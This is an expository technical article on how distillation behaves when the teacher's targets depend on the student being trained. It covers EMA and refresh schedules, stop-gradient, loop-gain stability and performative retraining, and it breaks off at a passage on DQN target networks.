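# Stability of distillation when the training target changes with the model being trained

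## What does it mean to train a model on a target it helps to make?

Knowledge distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Researchers first used it to reduce the computation needed to run large systems. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) used it to transfer what a group of large networks learned into a single smaller one. The teacher finished training before the student started, and the student's training could not change it.

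Much later work gives up that arrangement. The target may come from an older copy of the student, from the student with a worked solution in its prompt, or from the student's own guesses about unlabelled data. Each update to the student then sooner or later changes the target for later updates. This loop can settle, and the student may end up better than its original teacher. It can also oscillate, drift steadily in one direction, or end in useless output.

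### A student and a fixed target

An ordinary training label gives only the right answer, while a teacher's output also gives a probability for each wrong answer. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a good image classifier assigns a very small probability to a picture of a BMW being a garbage truck, and a far smaller one to it being a carrot. A student that learns the ratios between these probabilities learns something about how the teacher generalises.

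A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. This list of probabilities is the next-token distribution. According to *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of language models that teach themselves (Robert and Qader, 2026), the list has about 150,000 entries for Qwen3, a family of open language models. Distillation on a response of 1,024 tokens compares 1,024 pairs of these lists, one pair for each position.

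The usual measure of the gap between two lists is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Write p(v) for the teacher's probability of token v and q(v) for the student's. Then

KL(p‖q) = sum over all v of p(v) × log( p(v) / q(v) ).

The KL divergence is zero when the lists agree and positive otherwise. Many programs instead minimise the cross-entropy, which equals the KL divergence plus the entropy (the spread) of the teacher's list. Song and Zheng (2026) note in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that the two objectives are equivalent as long as the teacher's list stays fixed, because its entropy is then constant.

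In an example with a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C, the network computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The derivative of the KL divergence with respect to a token's logit is the student's probability minus the teacher's. At the start of the table below, these differences are +0.40 for A, −0.40 for B and 0 for C, so a gradient step of size 1 lowers A's logit by 0.40 and raises B's by the same amount.

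| | A | B | C | KL(p‖q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (the target) | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | |
| Student at the start | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| Student after one step | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Student after two steps | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

The corrections shrink as the gap closes, and the student converges to the target. In a real network, all the logits depend on the same weights, so a correction on one prompt also shifts the outputs on others.

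Swapping p and q gives the reverse KL divergence, which starts at 0.40 in this example, compared with 0.37 for the forward version. The forward version mostly penalises the student for giving too little probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher, while the reverse version mostly penalises it for giving probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. Both are smallest when the two lists agree, but the choice between them affects what the student learns when it cannot match the teacher exactly.

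### How an update gets back into the target

When the teacher and the training texts are fixed, the student's progress does not affect what it must match next. A feedback loop forms when the student influences whatever produces its targets, which can happen in several ways.

A model helps make its own target most directly when the teacher is a current or earlier copy of the student. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model as both, giving the teacher a question and an expert's demonstration but the student only the question. If the teacher and student had the same weights and the same input, the student would learn nothing, because p would equal q and every difference in the gradient would be zero. The two must therefore differ in some way, such as through older teacher weights, random noise in the input, or privileged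 context, which is information that only the teacher receives.

The student can also influence its target through its output, which serves as training data. In on-policy distillation, the student writes a response, called a rollout, and the teacher only scores it, token by token. Song and Zheng give the example of a student that makes a wrong step halfway through a mathematical solution, after which the teacher has to supply probabilities for continuing from the mistake. Each update changes what the student writes, and therefore the partial texts on which the teacher must give guidance. This happens even when the teacher is a different model with fixed weights, and the guidance may be poor on texts that the teacher would never have produced.

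A third way for a model to help make its own target is to label its own training data. A classifier with few labelled examples can predict labels for unlabelled ones and then train on those predictions. In *Mean teachers are better role models*, Tarvainen and Valpola (2017) describe such a model as both teacher and student. The targets it generates may be wrong, and giving them too much weight keeps the model from learning anything new, a problem they call confirmation bias.

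Sometimes the teacher is the student plus extra computation, such as a search, a hint, or several copies working together. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes iterated amplification, in which a human splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the student answer those, and the human combines their answers into a final one. The student then trains to produce that final answer directly. As the student improves, so do the answers that the human and the copies produce together, and the student "chases this moving target". The paper compares this with AlphaZero, the game-playing program, where a search takes the place of the human and the copies. That search optimises an external objective, winning the game, whereas amplification has no external objective and depends entirely on how the human divides the questions and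 combines the answers.

In the last route, an opponent or critic changes the target by responding to the student, so the teacher need not contain any part of the student. Song and Zheng describe methods that train a discriminator, a model that learns to judge the student's answers against examples from a teacher. These methods use the discriminator's judgments as the student's reward while both models continue to learn.

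These routes often occur together. The method of Shenfeld and colleagues uses shared weights, rollouts and the demonstration as a hint. Freezing the teacher's weights would remove the first route, but the student's rollouts could still change the questions the teacher is given.

### Four rules for moving the teacher

When the teacher is a version of the student, training needs a rule for setting the teacher's weights from the student's. Let S(t) be the student's weights after training step t, and T(t) the teacher's. Most setups use one of four rules, and *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (2026) lists the same four options for a language model that teaches itself.

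| Rule | Teacher's weights after step t | Average lag in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | T(t) = S(0) | t, growing without limit |
| Copied every step | T(t) = S(t) | 0 |
| Periodic refresh | T(t) = S(t) if t is a multiple of M, otherwise T(t−1) | (M − 1)/2 |
| Exponential moving average (EMA) | T(t) = (1 − alpha) × T(t−1) + alpha × S(t) | (1 − alpha)/alpha |

In the EMA rule, alpha is the fraction of the student mixed into the teacher at each step, so the teacher changes slowly when alpha is small. The four rules are all cases of one rule with two parameters, alpha and the interval between teacher updates. *Kaizen* (2021), a speech-recognition method, uses this general rule. If alpha is 0, its teacher never changes. If alpha is 1, the rule is periodic refresh, because the student replaces the teacher at each interval. When the interval is one step, the rule is the ordinary EMA, or a copy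 at every step if alpha is 1.

The lag is how far the teacher trails behind the student. Under periodic refresh, the teacher's age runs 0, 1, 2 and so on up to M − 1 and then drops back to 0, so on average it is (M − 1)/2, or roughly M/2. For the EMA, substitute the rule into itself repeatedly:

T(t) = alpha × S(t) + alpha(1 − alpha) × S(t−1) + alpha(1 − alpha)² × S(t−2) + …

An exponential moving average (EMA) teacher is a blend of all past students, in which the student from k steps ago has weight alpha(1 − alpha)^k. Their weighted average age is (1 − alpha)/alpha, which is close to 1/alpha when alpha is small. *When Should the Teacher Move?* (Guo, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a study of update schedules for language models, matches this average to the average lag of a periodically refreshed teacher to compare the two rules fairly. A refresh every 50 steps gives an average lag of 24.5 steps,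 and an EMA with alpha = 0.04 gives 24.

Two teachers with the same average lag can still take in the student's errors at different times. If the student takes a bad step just after a refresh with M = 50, none of it reaches the teacher for nearly 50 steps, and then whatever remains arrives all at once. An EMA teacher with alpha = 0.04 takes in 4 per cent of the student's current weights immediately. But about 13 per cent of its average comes from students at least 50 steps old, and a teacher refreshed every 50 steps never uses weights that old. Lag also doesn't measure the distance between student and teacher, which can be far greater after 25 steps at a high learning rate than after 25 at a low one.

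Papers use opposite conventions for the EMA rate. Guo and colleagues use alpha for the share of the student mixed into the teacher. Tarvainen and Valpola use alpha for the share of the old teacher kept, so their values of 0.99 and 0.999 correspond to mixing in 0.01 and 0.001, with lags of about 100 and 1,000 steps. The meaning of tau varies too. In *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020), a method for learning from unlabelled images, tau is the share kept and starts at 0.996. In *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), a reinforcement-learning method with a slowly moving target network, tau is the share mixed in and equals 0.005. Despite these different values, the two teachers move at nearly the same speed, with lags of about 250 and 200 steps. Copying a rate from one paper into another's formula can therefore make a teacher that was meant to change very slowly almost identical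 to the student.

### What stop-gradient does and does not do

When teacher and student share weights, the loss depends on those weights through both the student's output and the target. An optimiser that can adjust both could close the gap in the three-token example by raising the student's probability for B or by lowering the teacher's. Lowering the teacher's probability would reduce the loss but make the teacher worse.

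Stop-gradient prevents the student's gradient from flowing through the target. The program computes the target, then treats it as a constant when computing the gradient. *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (Chen and He, 2020) implements this in one line of code for an image network that supplies its own target at every step.

But the target is constant only for that one step. Suppose the teacher in the example is the student itself plus a hint, which divides the probability of A by three, multiplies that of B by seven thirds and leaves C alone, before all three are rescaled to add up to one. Applied to the initial student, this gives exactly the target in the table: 0.20, 0.70 and 0.10. The student takes its first step with stop-gradient switched on and arrives at 0.42, 0.47 and 0.11, as before. If the student is then copied into the teacher and the same hint is applied, the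 new target is 0.10, 0.82 and 0.08. The target for B has risen from 0.70 to 0.82 because the student changed, even though no gradient passed through the teacher. After another step and another copy, the student's probability for B is 0.62 and the target is 0.88.

Shenfeld and colleagues use the same combination. They hold the teacher fixed when computing the gradient, then update it between steps with an exponential moving average (EMA) of the student's weights. Robert and Qader therefore distinguish stop-gradient from frozen weights. Stop-gradient only prevents differentiation through the teacher within a step, so the teacher's weights can still follow the student between steps. Freezing the weights for the whole run prevents this, but it does not block the other routes by which the student can affect the target.

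When the teacher changes during training, a falling loss no longer proves progress. In ordinary training the loss is a fixed function that the optimiser reduces. Here every change to the teacher changes that function, so the gap between student and teacher can shrink because the student has learned something or merely because the teacher has moved closer to the student. Grill and colleagues conjecture that, for their method, there is no single loss that student and teacher jointly descend. Chen and He, by contrast, suggest that training alternates between fitting the network with the targets held fixed and recomputing the targets with the network held fixed. Such alternating procedures can be well behaved, but whether a particular one is depends on how strongly the target responds to changes in the teacher, which stop-gradient does not control.

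### Runaway, oscillation, collapse and staleness

If the copying and hinting in the example continue, the target for B keeps rising, and the student and teacher agree only when B's probability reaches one. This is a good outcome if B is the right answer, because the student has learned to give it without the hint. If B is wrong, the same process is a runaway, in which each new target reinforces the student's error and makes it larger. Telling the two cases apart requires information from outside the loop, such as a correct label or a test of the answer.

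An oscillation is a deviation that repeatedly overshoots and reverses. For example, the probability of B might climb past its proper value, fall below it and climb again. These swings may shrink, which makes them harmless in the end, or they may stay the same size or grow.

Collapse is the end state of a failed run, in which the model gives the same output for every input, repeats itself endlessly, or has zero accuracy. Some papers use the word differently, which makes them look more contradictory than they are. Guo and colleagues record a collapse at the first test where average accuracy falls below 1 per cent. Robert and Qader mean a gradual narrowing of the lines of reasoning that a model can produce. This may happen while the model's average score is still rising, so a model can easily have collapsed in their sense but not by Guo and colleagues' definition.

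The opposite problem is staleness, where the teacher lags so far behind the student that its targets ignore what the student has since learned and may eventually hold it back. Rollouts can go stale too. Song and Zheng point out that fresh scores on an older student's response update the guidance, but the response still contains mistakes that the current student may no longer make. *It Takes Two* (2026), which trains language models to handle private information properly, notes that a fixed teacher becomes stale as training proceeds, while a teacher identical to the current student can reinforce errors that would otherwise have disappeared. Moving the teacher toward the student faster reduces staleness, but the student's mistakes then enter its own targets sooner.

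## Why can such a loop oscillate or run away?

When the student moves towards its target, the target moves in response. Whether they converge depends largely on the loop gain, g, which is how far the target moves when the teacher's state moves by one unit. With a gain of one half, each movement causes a smaller one, and the loop settles. With a gain above one, the target moves away faster than the student approaches it. With a large negative gain, the target moves back past the student, which then overshoots in the other direction.

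### A loop with one number

Suppose the student is a single number s and the teacher a single number t. The target is b + g × t, where b comes from outside the loop. At each step the student covers a fraction eta of the distance to the target, and the teacher, an EMA, covers a fraction alpha of the distance to the student:

s ← s + eta × (b + g × t − s)

t ← t + alpha × (s − t)

Both lines use the values from before the step. The loop is at rest when student, teacher and target all equal b/(1 − g). The error is the distance from that point.

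Without lag, the teacher always equals the student, and each step multiplies the error by 1 − eta × (1 − g), where eta = 0.5 in this example.

With g = 1.1 and b = −0.1, the resting point is 1. A student at 1.1 gets a target of 1.11, which is further from the resting point. The student moves halfway to the target, to 1.105, so its error grows by a factor of 1.05. Repeating this makes the student run away, with its error doubling about every 14 steps. A student that starts slightly below 1 runs away downwards at the same rate.

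With g = −4 and b = 5, the resting point is again 1, but a student at 1.1 gets a target of 0.6. It moves halfway, to 0.85, and the next target is 1.6, which takes it to 1.225. Each step multiplies the error by −1.5, so the student alternates between above and below 1, landing farther away each time. A feedback prompt would have this gain if answers ten words too long led to targets forty words too short.

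In both cases the student learns correctly, in that every step moves it towards its current target. Lowering the learning rate can stop the oscillation but not the runaway. With g = −4, the swings shrink for any eta below 0.4, and eta = 0.2 takes the student to the resting point in one step. With g = 1.1, the factor is 1 + 0.1 × eta, which is above one however small eta is.

### What a slow teacher can and cannot cure

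An EMA teacher with alpha = 0.1 reduces the runaway factor from 1.05 to about 1.008 per step. The error then takes about 85 steps to double instead of 14, and with alpha = 0.01 it takes about 700. A training run of a few hundred steps could therefore look stable while the error is still running away. No positive alpha removes the problem, because the student's error eventually exceeds the teacher's, and each update then increases the teacher's error.

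The same teacher does damp the oscillation if alpha is small enough. With g = −4 and alpha = 0.1, student and teacher spiral in towards the resting point, taking about 12 steps per cycle, and the error is multiplied by about 0.81 at each step. At alpha = 1/3 this factor is exactly one, so the loop oscillates forever with a period of about 6.6 steps, and at larger values of alpha the oscillations grow.

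For eta and alpha between 0 and 1, the loop settles if the gain g is below 1 and 1 − g is below 1/eta + 1/alpha. For any negative gain, a small enough alpha satisfies the second condition, but changing alpha does not affect the first.

With periodic refresh, each refresh multiplies the error by g if the student has had time to fit its target fully. With g = 1.1 and a refresh every 50 steps, the error takes about 360 steps to double, so this lag also slows a runaway without stopping it. With g = −4, each refresh multiplies the error by −4, compared with −1.5 when the teacher copies the student at every step. Longer intervals spread that growth over more steps, but no interval stops it.

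Refreshing the teacher less often can destabilise a stable loop. With g = −2 and a copy at every step, each refresh multiplies the error by −0.5, so it shrinks quickly. With a copy every two steps, each refresh multiplies the error by −1.25, so it grows. This happens because the student moves further towards an overcorrected target before the next copy.

| Teacher rule (eta = 0.5) | Gains at which the loop settles | Error factor, g = 1.1 | Error factor, g = −4 |
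|---|---|---|---|
| Copied every step | −3 < g < 1 | 1.05 per step | −1.5 per step |
| EMA, alpha = 0.1 | −11 < g < 1 | 1.008 per step | 0.81 per step, spiralling |
| Refreshed after a full fit | −1 < g < 1 | 1.1 per refresh | −4 per refresh |

Two teachers with the same average lag can therefore have opposite effects on the same loop.

### When waiting between refreshes helps

With only one number, a longer refresh interval never rescues an unstable loop. With two it can, because a network may learn some things much faster than others. Let e be the student's pair of errors and ē the pair that the teacher has held since the last refresh. Each step is

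e ← e + eta × H × (K × ē − e),

with eta = 0.5. H makes the second number learn at a tenth of the speed of the first. K, whose rows are (1.5, 2.5) and (−1, −1.5), plays the part of the gain: the first number's target is 1.5 times its own old error plus 2.5 times the second's, and the second's target is minus the first's old error minus 1.5 times its own.

| Steps between refreshes | Distance the slow number covers towards its target | Error factor per refresh |
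|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.08 |
| 10 | 40% | 1.00 |
| 20 | 64% | 0.84 |
| 50 | 92% | 0.59 |
| Full fit | 100% | 0.50 |

The first number would run away on its own because its gain on itself is 1.5. The second number counteracts this. When the first is too high, the second's target falls, and a low second number then lowers the first's target. But the second learns slowly. If the teacher copies the student at every step, the teacher picks up the first number's growth when the second has moved only a twentieth of the way to its target. A longer interval between copies gives the second time to move further. At ten steps the factor is just under one, so the loop barely settles.

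Waiting too long between refreshes also slows convergence. The error shrinks fastest per training step with a refresh about every 37 steps, which halves it in about 62 steps. With a refresh every 100 steps, halving takes about 102. A slow EMA with alpha = 0.01 also works here, shrinking the error by about 1.2 per cent per step, roughly as fast as the best refresh interval.

A loop that eventually settles may still get worse first. Suppose the student fits fully between target refreshes and starts with errors of 0 and 1. The errors become 2.5 and −1.5 after one refresh, then 0 and −0.25 after the next. Someone who stopped the run after the first refresh would reasonably have concluded that the loop was running away.

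Lee (2026), in *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning*, proves similar results for a simple form of reinforcement learning in which a lagged copy of the student, called a target network, helps to supply the targets. Stability when the student is copied at every step does not imply stability when it fits the targets fully between copies, or vice versa. If the full-fit case is stable and the learning rate is suitable, training converges with any sufficiently long refresh interval or any sufficiently slow EMA. At intermediate intervals, lengthening the interval does not always make training more stable.

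In Lee's proof, the targets depend on whichever action currently looks best, so the matrix that multiplies the error can change from step to step. Lee therefore uses the joint spectral radius, the fastest long-run growth rate that any sequence of the possible matrices can produce. If this radius is below one, convergence is guaranteed. The guarantee covers models that are linear in their weights, and applying it to a given problem requires showing that the radius is below one.

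### Teachers that stay ahead of the student

At a gain of exactly one, the target is always the same distance beyond the teacher. This happens in the earlier three-token example, where the hint multiplies the odds of B against A by seven and so adds 1.95 to the teacher's log-odds, whatever their value. There is no resting point, and in the one-number model the student climbs at a steady speed. An EMA teacher with alpha = 0.1 cuts that speed to a sixth but does not stop the climb.

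*ADVISD* (Agrawal, Cui and colleagues, 2026) analyses a teacher that changes with the model being trained. It trains a small language model to advise a larger one whose weights stay fixed. The teacher is a copy of the advisor that also sees feedback from the finished task. In the paper's simplified theory, the advisor has one parameter, the log-odds of choosing the better of two pieces of advice, and learns only from failures. Each kind of failure produces a target, and some targets favour the better advice more strongly than others. If the targets stay fixed during training, the advisor settles at their average, weighted by how often each kind of failure occurs.

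An appendix covers two kinds of moving target. In the first, each target moves by a fraction kappa of the student's movement, with kappa below one, and otherwise stays tied to its original position. The loop gain is then kappa. The resting point does not change, but the speed of learning is multiplied by 1 − kappa, so learning is ten times slower when kappa = 0.9. In the second, one kind of failure always gives a target a fixed distance ahead of the student, while the other kind gives a target equal to the student. The log-odds of choosing the better advice then rise forever, and the probability of choosing it approaches one.

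Failing to settle is the better outcome here. In the appendix's numerical illustration with fixed targets, the advisor ends up choosing the better advice 65 per cent of the time and succeeds on 56 per cent of tasks. Always choosing that advice would raise success to 70 per cent. Failing to settle helps only because the theory assumes that the target leads in the right direction. Agrawal and colleagues use the two examples to show that stop-gradient alone does not preserve a proof about where training ends, and they do not assume that either example describes their real teacher.

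### A teacher that extrapolates from its student

A gain above one can arise from a technique that looks harmless when applied once. *The Teacher Is Already Inside* (Zhang, 2026) studies looped language models, which pass each token through the same stack of layers several times. The model can give a next-token distribution after every pass, and the last is usually better than the first. Zhang builds a teacher by extending the change between them. For each possible next token, the teacher's log-probability is the last pass's log-probability plus a fraction w of the change from the first pass to the last. With w = 0.5, the total change from the first pass is 1.5 times as large.

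The student has a definite target to reach if the teacher uses the model's original weights, but Zhang proves that it has none if the teacher is recomputed from the current model. Let f be the original difference in log-probability between the last and first passes. If the first pass stays fixed and the student matches its teacher exactly in each round of training, the difference after k rounds is (1 + w)^k × f, apart from a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one.

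If the current difference is D, the new teacher's difference is D + wD, or (1 + w)D. The student matches it, and the next teacher extends this larger difference by the same proportion. The only fixed point is the first pass itself, where the difference is zero. Any small departure from it grows by a factor of 1 + w every round, so the loop gain is 1 + w.

For w = 0.5, five rounds multiply the original difference by 7.6. In an invented example, the probability of a common token rises from 0.3 on the first pass to 0.6 on the last, and that of a very rare token rises from 0.000001 to 0.0001. The rare token is still extremely unlikely, but its probability has grown by a factor of 100, compared with 2 for the common token.

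| Round | Multiple of the original difference | Odds of the rare token against the common one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 to 6,000 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1 to 850 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 1 to 45 |
| 3 | 3.38 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 4 | 5.06 | 1,330 to 1 |
| 5 | 7.59 | 27 million to 1 |

One round preserves the original preference. But when the operation is repeated on its own result, the student ends up choosing whichever token gained most in relative terms between the passes, however unsuitable that token is.

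Zhang's experiments use only the frozen version, which raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 61.15 to 63.69 per cent. The divergence is therefore a theorem about ideal rounds with perfect fitting, and Zhang reports no run that failed this way. The one-number model suggests that imperfect fitting would slow the divergence but not prevent it, since a gain of 1.5 is unstable at every learning rate. Zhang also points out that refreshing the teacher does not cause this divergence when the teacher is the current last pass without extrapolation. D-LoopOPD, an earlier method for looped models, uses such a teacher, and its recursion has no factor above one.

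### How teacher movement changes the loss

*Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that teaches itself with the help of a reference solution. The paper is mainly concerned with the student picking up traces of a solution it cannot see, but its appendix measures instability through the loss by splitting the change over one step into two parts.

The change in loss over one update is the sum of the student's progress and the teacher's drift. Progress is the change in loss when the student updates and the old teacher stays fixed, and it is zero or negative as long as the gradient step doesn't increase that loss. Drift is the change in loss when the teacher then updates and the new student stays fixed, and it can have either sign. If the drift is positive and larger than the size of the progress, the loss rises even though the student made a correct step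 towards its target.

In the three-token example, the first step reduces the student's loss against the old target from 0.37 to 0.12, so the progress is −0.25. Copying the student into the teacher then moves B's target from 0.70 to 0.82, which raises the loss to 0.28. This drift of +0.16 cancels nearly two thirds of the progress.

Yang and colleagues describe their theorem as a result about training instability, but it only shows that the loss can get worse. It doesn't bound the drift or show that drift exceeds progress in any actual run. The loop gain, g, provides some of this missing information. In the one-number model with no lag, the target moves g units for each unit the student moves, so the gain and the learning rate together determine whether the gap between student and target widens.

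The drift can be positive even when the model is improving. In the three-token example, if B is the right answer, the drift is positive because the teacher has improved. The split is still useful for diagnosis. A researcher can save the old teacher and evaluate the new student against both teachers to see how much of the change in loss came from the student and how much from the teacher.

### Retraining on data that the model has changed

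The most general convergence condition comes from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which involves no teacher network and considers models whose predictions change the outcomes they predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank then retrains on the new data and changes its rates again. The same feedback loop occurs when a student's rollouts become part of its training data.

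The convergence condition depends on three quantities. Epsilon, the sensitivity of the data, limits how far the distribution can move per unit change in the model's weights, measured by how much probability has to shift and how far. Gamma is the minimum curvature of the loss, and a larger gamma means that a change in the data can move the best-fitting model less. Beta limits how fast the loss's gradient can change when the weights or the data change. If two different models are each replaced by the best fit to the data they produce, the distance between them is multiplied by at most epsilon × beta/gamma. When this ratio is below one, repeated retraining converges to a single stable model. The ratio corresponds to the size of g when each round of retraining fits the model fully.

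One of their examples is almost exactly the one-number model. The outcome is a coin flip whose bias depends partly on the model's own prediction. Each full retraining replaces the weight theta with mu + epsilon × theta, where mu is the outside signal b and epsilon is the gain. With mu = 0.2 and epsilon = 0.25, a weight that starts at zero moves to 0.2, 0.25 and 0.2625 and converges to about 0.267.

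The loop can oscillate when the data react abruptly to the model's predictions. In another example, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half, and 1 otherwise. Each retrained model fits the previous model's data exactly, but its own prediction then flips the outcome, so the predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever. Perdomo and colleagues also prove that retraining can fail to converge if any one of their three assumptions fails. For instance, if the loss has no minimum curvature, the best fit can jump between −1 and 1 with each retraining, however small the sensitivity is.

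A loop that falls outside the condition can still settle. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, says only that any guarantee is lost when an assumption is broken. The condition also does not account for the direction in which the target moves. For single gradient steps, Perdomo and colleagues prove convergence only for a narrower range of sensitivities. In the one-number model with eta = 0.5, that guarantee covers gains between about −0.29 and 0.29, but the loop settles for any gain between −3 and 1.

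*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) proves that full retraining is guaranteed to converge on a wider class of problems when it uses data from the last two models instead of only the latest. In this proof, using two models gives the widest guarantee, and using more than five gives a narrower one than using the latest alone. This is similar to the EMA, where some averaging over past students damps a reaction, but the theorem covers averaging data from past models, not averaging their weights.

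A stable model can also have a higher error than one that is not stable. In the coin example, the stable weight of 0.267 gives an average squared error of 0.179, but a weight of 0.4 would give 0.170. The model with a weight of 0.4 is badly calibrated, since it predicts 90 per cent for an event that happens 80 per cent of the time, but its predictions make the outcomes less random and so easier to predict. Retraining would move the weight away from 0.4 because each round treats the current data as fixed.

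The difference can be far larger. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a problem in which retraining has one stable model, and that model is the worst possible one for the data it brings about. This happens when the sensitivity is more than half of gamma/beta. If the sensitivity is also below gamma/beta, the convergence theorem still applies, so retraining reliably converges to this model.

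### A loop that shrinks to zero

Repeated distillation can also destroy useful information while remaining stable. *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020) analyses a model that learns first from real labels, then from its own predictions, then from the predictions of the resulting model, and so on. Each round produces the simplest function, as measured by a chosen penalty, that fits its targets to within a fixed error tolerance.

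The fitted function is a sum of components, and each round multiplies each component by d/(c + d), where d is large for components that the penalty treats as simple and c is the strength of the penalty in that round. Every factor is below one because c is positive. If c stayed at 1, a component with d = 10 would keep 75 per cent of its original size after three rounds, while one with d = 0.5 would keep under 4 per cent. But c rises as the targets shrink, so the decay accelerates. Eventually the targets are so small that the zero function fits them within the tolerance, and every later round returns zero.

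The first few rounds can help because the components that vanish fastest are often mostly noise. Mobahi and colleagues fitted a curve to 11 noisy points from a sine wave. The curve improved at first, then became too flat, and collapsed to zero after four fits. They also ran more than ten rounds with neural networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small labelled images. Accuracy on new images rose and then fell, as the theory predicts. The theory covers regression with a particular kind of penalty, which approximates only very wide networks, so the experiments support the general pattern but not the exact rates.

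In the one-number model, this is a gain between zero and one with b = 0, since the real labels enter only in the first round. The loop therefore settles at zero. Keeping some real labels in every target would prevent this. If half of each target came from the original labels and c stayed at 1, the component with d = 10 would level off at 83 per cent of its original size and the one with d = 0.5 at 20 per cent. A low gain prevents runaway, but whether the loop settles at a useful point depends on the outside signal.

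### What the linear models leave out

Real training is noisy because each step uses a small sample of data or rollouts. Suppose the error shrinks by a factor of 0.9 per step and every step adds an independent random disturbance. The error's typical size then settles at 2.3 times that of a single disturbance. With a factor of 0.99 it settles at 7.1 times, and with a factor of exactly one it grows without limit. A loop close to the edge of stability can thus produce large, irregular swings even though its average error would shrink. Perdomo and colleagues prove a similar result for retraining on finite samples. With enough data in each round, the model reaches a small region around the stable point and stays there, but the proof requires the sensitivity to be below half the limit that applies without sampling noise.

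A network's loop gain also changes during training and can differ between prompts. Suppose the target is tanh(1.1 × t), where tanh is a curve that flattens out at −1 and 1. Near zero the gain is 1.1, so a small error grows at first, but the curve flattens farther from zero, so the loop settles at about 0.50. The linear model correctly predicts that the student moves away from zero, but not where it stops. Probabilities can't exceed one, so a runaway in a language model may similarly end with nearly all the probability on one token.

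A large change in a neural network's weights may barely affect its outputs, so *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) states its convergence condition in terms of how the data respond to changes in predictions. If the set of functions the network can represent is not convex, meaning that the average of two of them may lie outside the set, the theorem only guarantees that training gets close to a stable model. How close depends on how well the network can approximate the functions needed.

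The optimiser also affects how the loop behaves. Adam, a common choice for language models, divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so eta is not constant. This can turn an exponential runaway into a steadier drift, because larger gradients no longer produce proportionally larger steps. It can also keep a student jumping around a resting point, because the steps may not shrink as fast as the error. Momentum, which carries part of each update into the next, adds another delay to the loop. Agrawal and colleagues explicitly exclude the optimiser and the evolving language model from their theory.

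Researchers could estimate the gain in a real run by changing the teacher's weights slightly and measuring how far its targets move on a fixed set of prompts. The estimate would hold only for small changes from those weights, so they would have to repeat the measurement as training went on.

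## What did reinforcement learning find out about target networks?

Reinforcement learning trains a program to choose actions that earn reward. Many of its methods train a network on targets that the same network helps to compute, so a runaway is possible. The usual remedy is a target network, a lagged copy of that network that supplies part of each target. The lag stops the runaway in some cases and only slows it in others.

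### Training one estimate on another

Q-learning estimates a value Q(s, a) for each state s and action a. This is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then acts as well as possible. A discount factor, gamma, makes later rewards count for less. When an action earns reward r and leads to state s′, the target for its value is

r + gamma × (the highest value of any action in s′).

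If the reward is 1, gamma is 0.9 and the best next action has an estimated value of 5, the target is 5.5. Only the reward comes from the environment, because the 5 is the network's own estimate. Training one estimate on another like this is called bootstrapping.

If the agent stores each value separately in a table, an error of 1 in the next state's value moves the target by at most 0.9, so the loop gain is below one and the errors shrink. But a network uses the same weights for many states, so an update that raises one state's value may raise the next state's value even more, which can push the gain above one.

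If the teacher were permanently frozen, the agent could learn the next reward, but its estimate of all later rewards would still come from the teacher's initial estimate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 text, therefore describes periodically copying the agent's weights to the teacher as a compromise between a target that changes at every step and one that never changes.

### Two states and one weight

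*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with a standard example from 1997. A model with a single weight w gives one state the value w and another the value 2w. All rewards are zero, so the correct weight is zero. Training uses only the transition from the first state to the second.

With gamma = 0.9, the target for the first state is 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w. A step size of 0.1 moves w a tenth of the way toward that target, which multiplies w by 1.08. The second state's value and the next target grow by the same factor, so w doubles about every nine steps from any non-zero starting value.

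This is a one-number loop with a gain of 1.8, so a target network can only slow the growth:

| Steps between refreshes | Growth of w per refresh | Steps for w to double |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 9 |
| 10 | 1.52 | 17 |
| 50 | 1.80 | 59 |
| 100 | 1.80 | 118 |

Three ingredients combine to cause the runaway, and removing any one of them stops it:

- **Function approximation** means that one set of weights serves many states. With a separate weight for each state, training the first state would leave the second state's value, and hence the target, unchanged.
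- **Bootstrapping** makes the target depend on an estimate. If the target were the reward that actually follows, which is zero, each step would multiply w by 0.9.
- **Off-policy data** come from a different way of acting than the one the agent is learning about, so some states appear too rarely in training. Suppose the second state nearly always leads back to itself. Each update on that transition multiplies w by about 0.96. One such update for every update on the first transition is too few to stop the growth, but three are enough.

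Reinforcement-learning researchers call this combination the deadly triad. It can cause divergence but doesn't always. Van Hasselt and colleagues add a second learnable number, u, to the example, so that the two values become w(1 + u) and w(2 + u). When training uses both states equally often, the original model diverges, while the extended model's values grow at first and then return to zero.

### The target network in the deep Q-network

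In 2015, researchers at Google DeepMind published the deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play 49 Atari video games from the screen image. It combined all three elements of the deadly triad. Its target network was a copy of the student that stayed fixed for 10,000 updates at a time. It also used experience replay, which stores past transitions and trains on random samples of them.

The developers tested both components by switching each one on and off in shorter runs on five games. These were the average scores:

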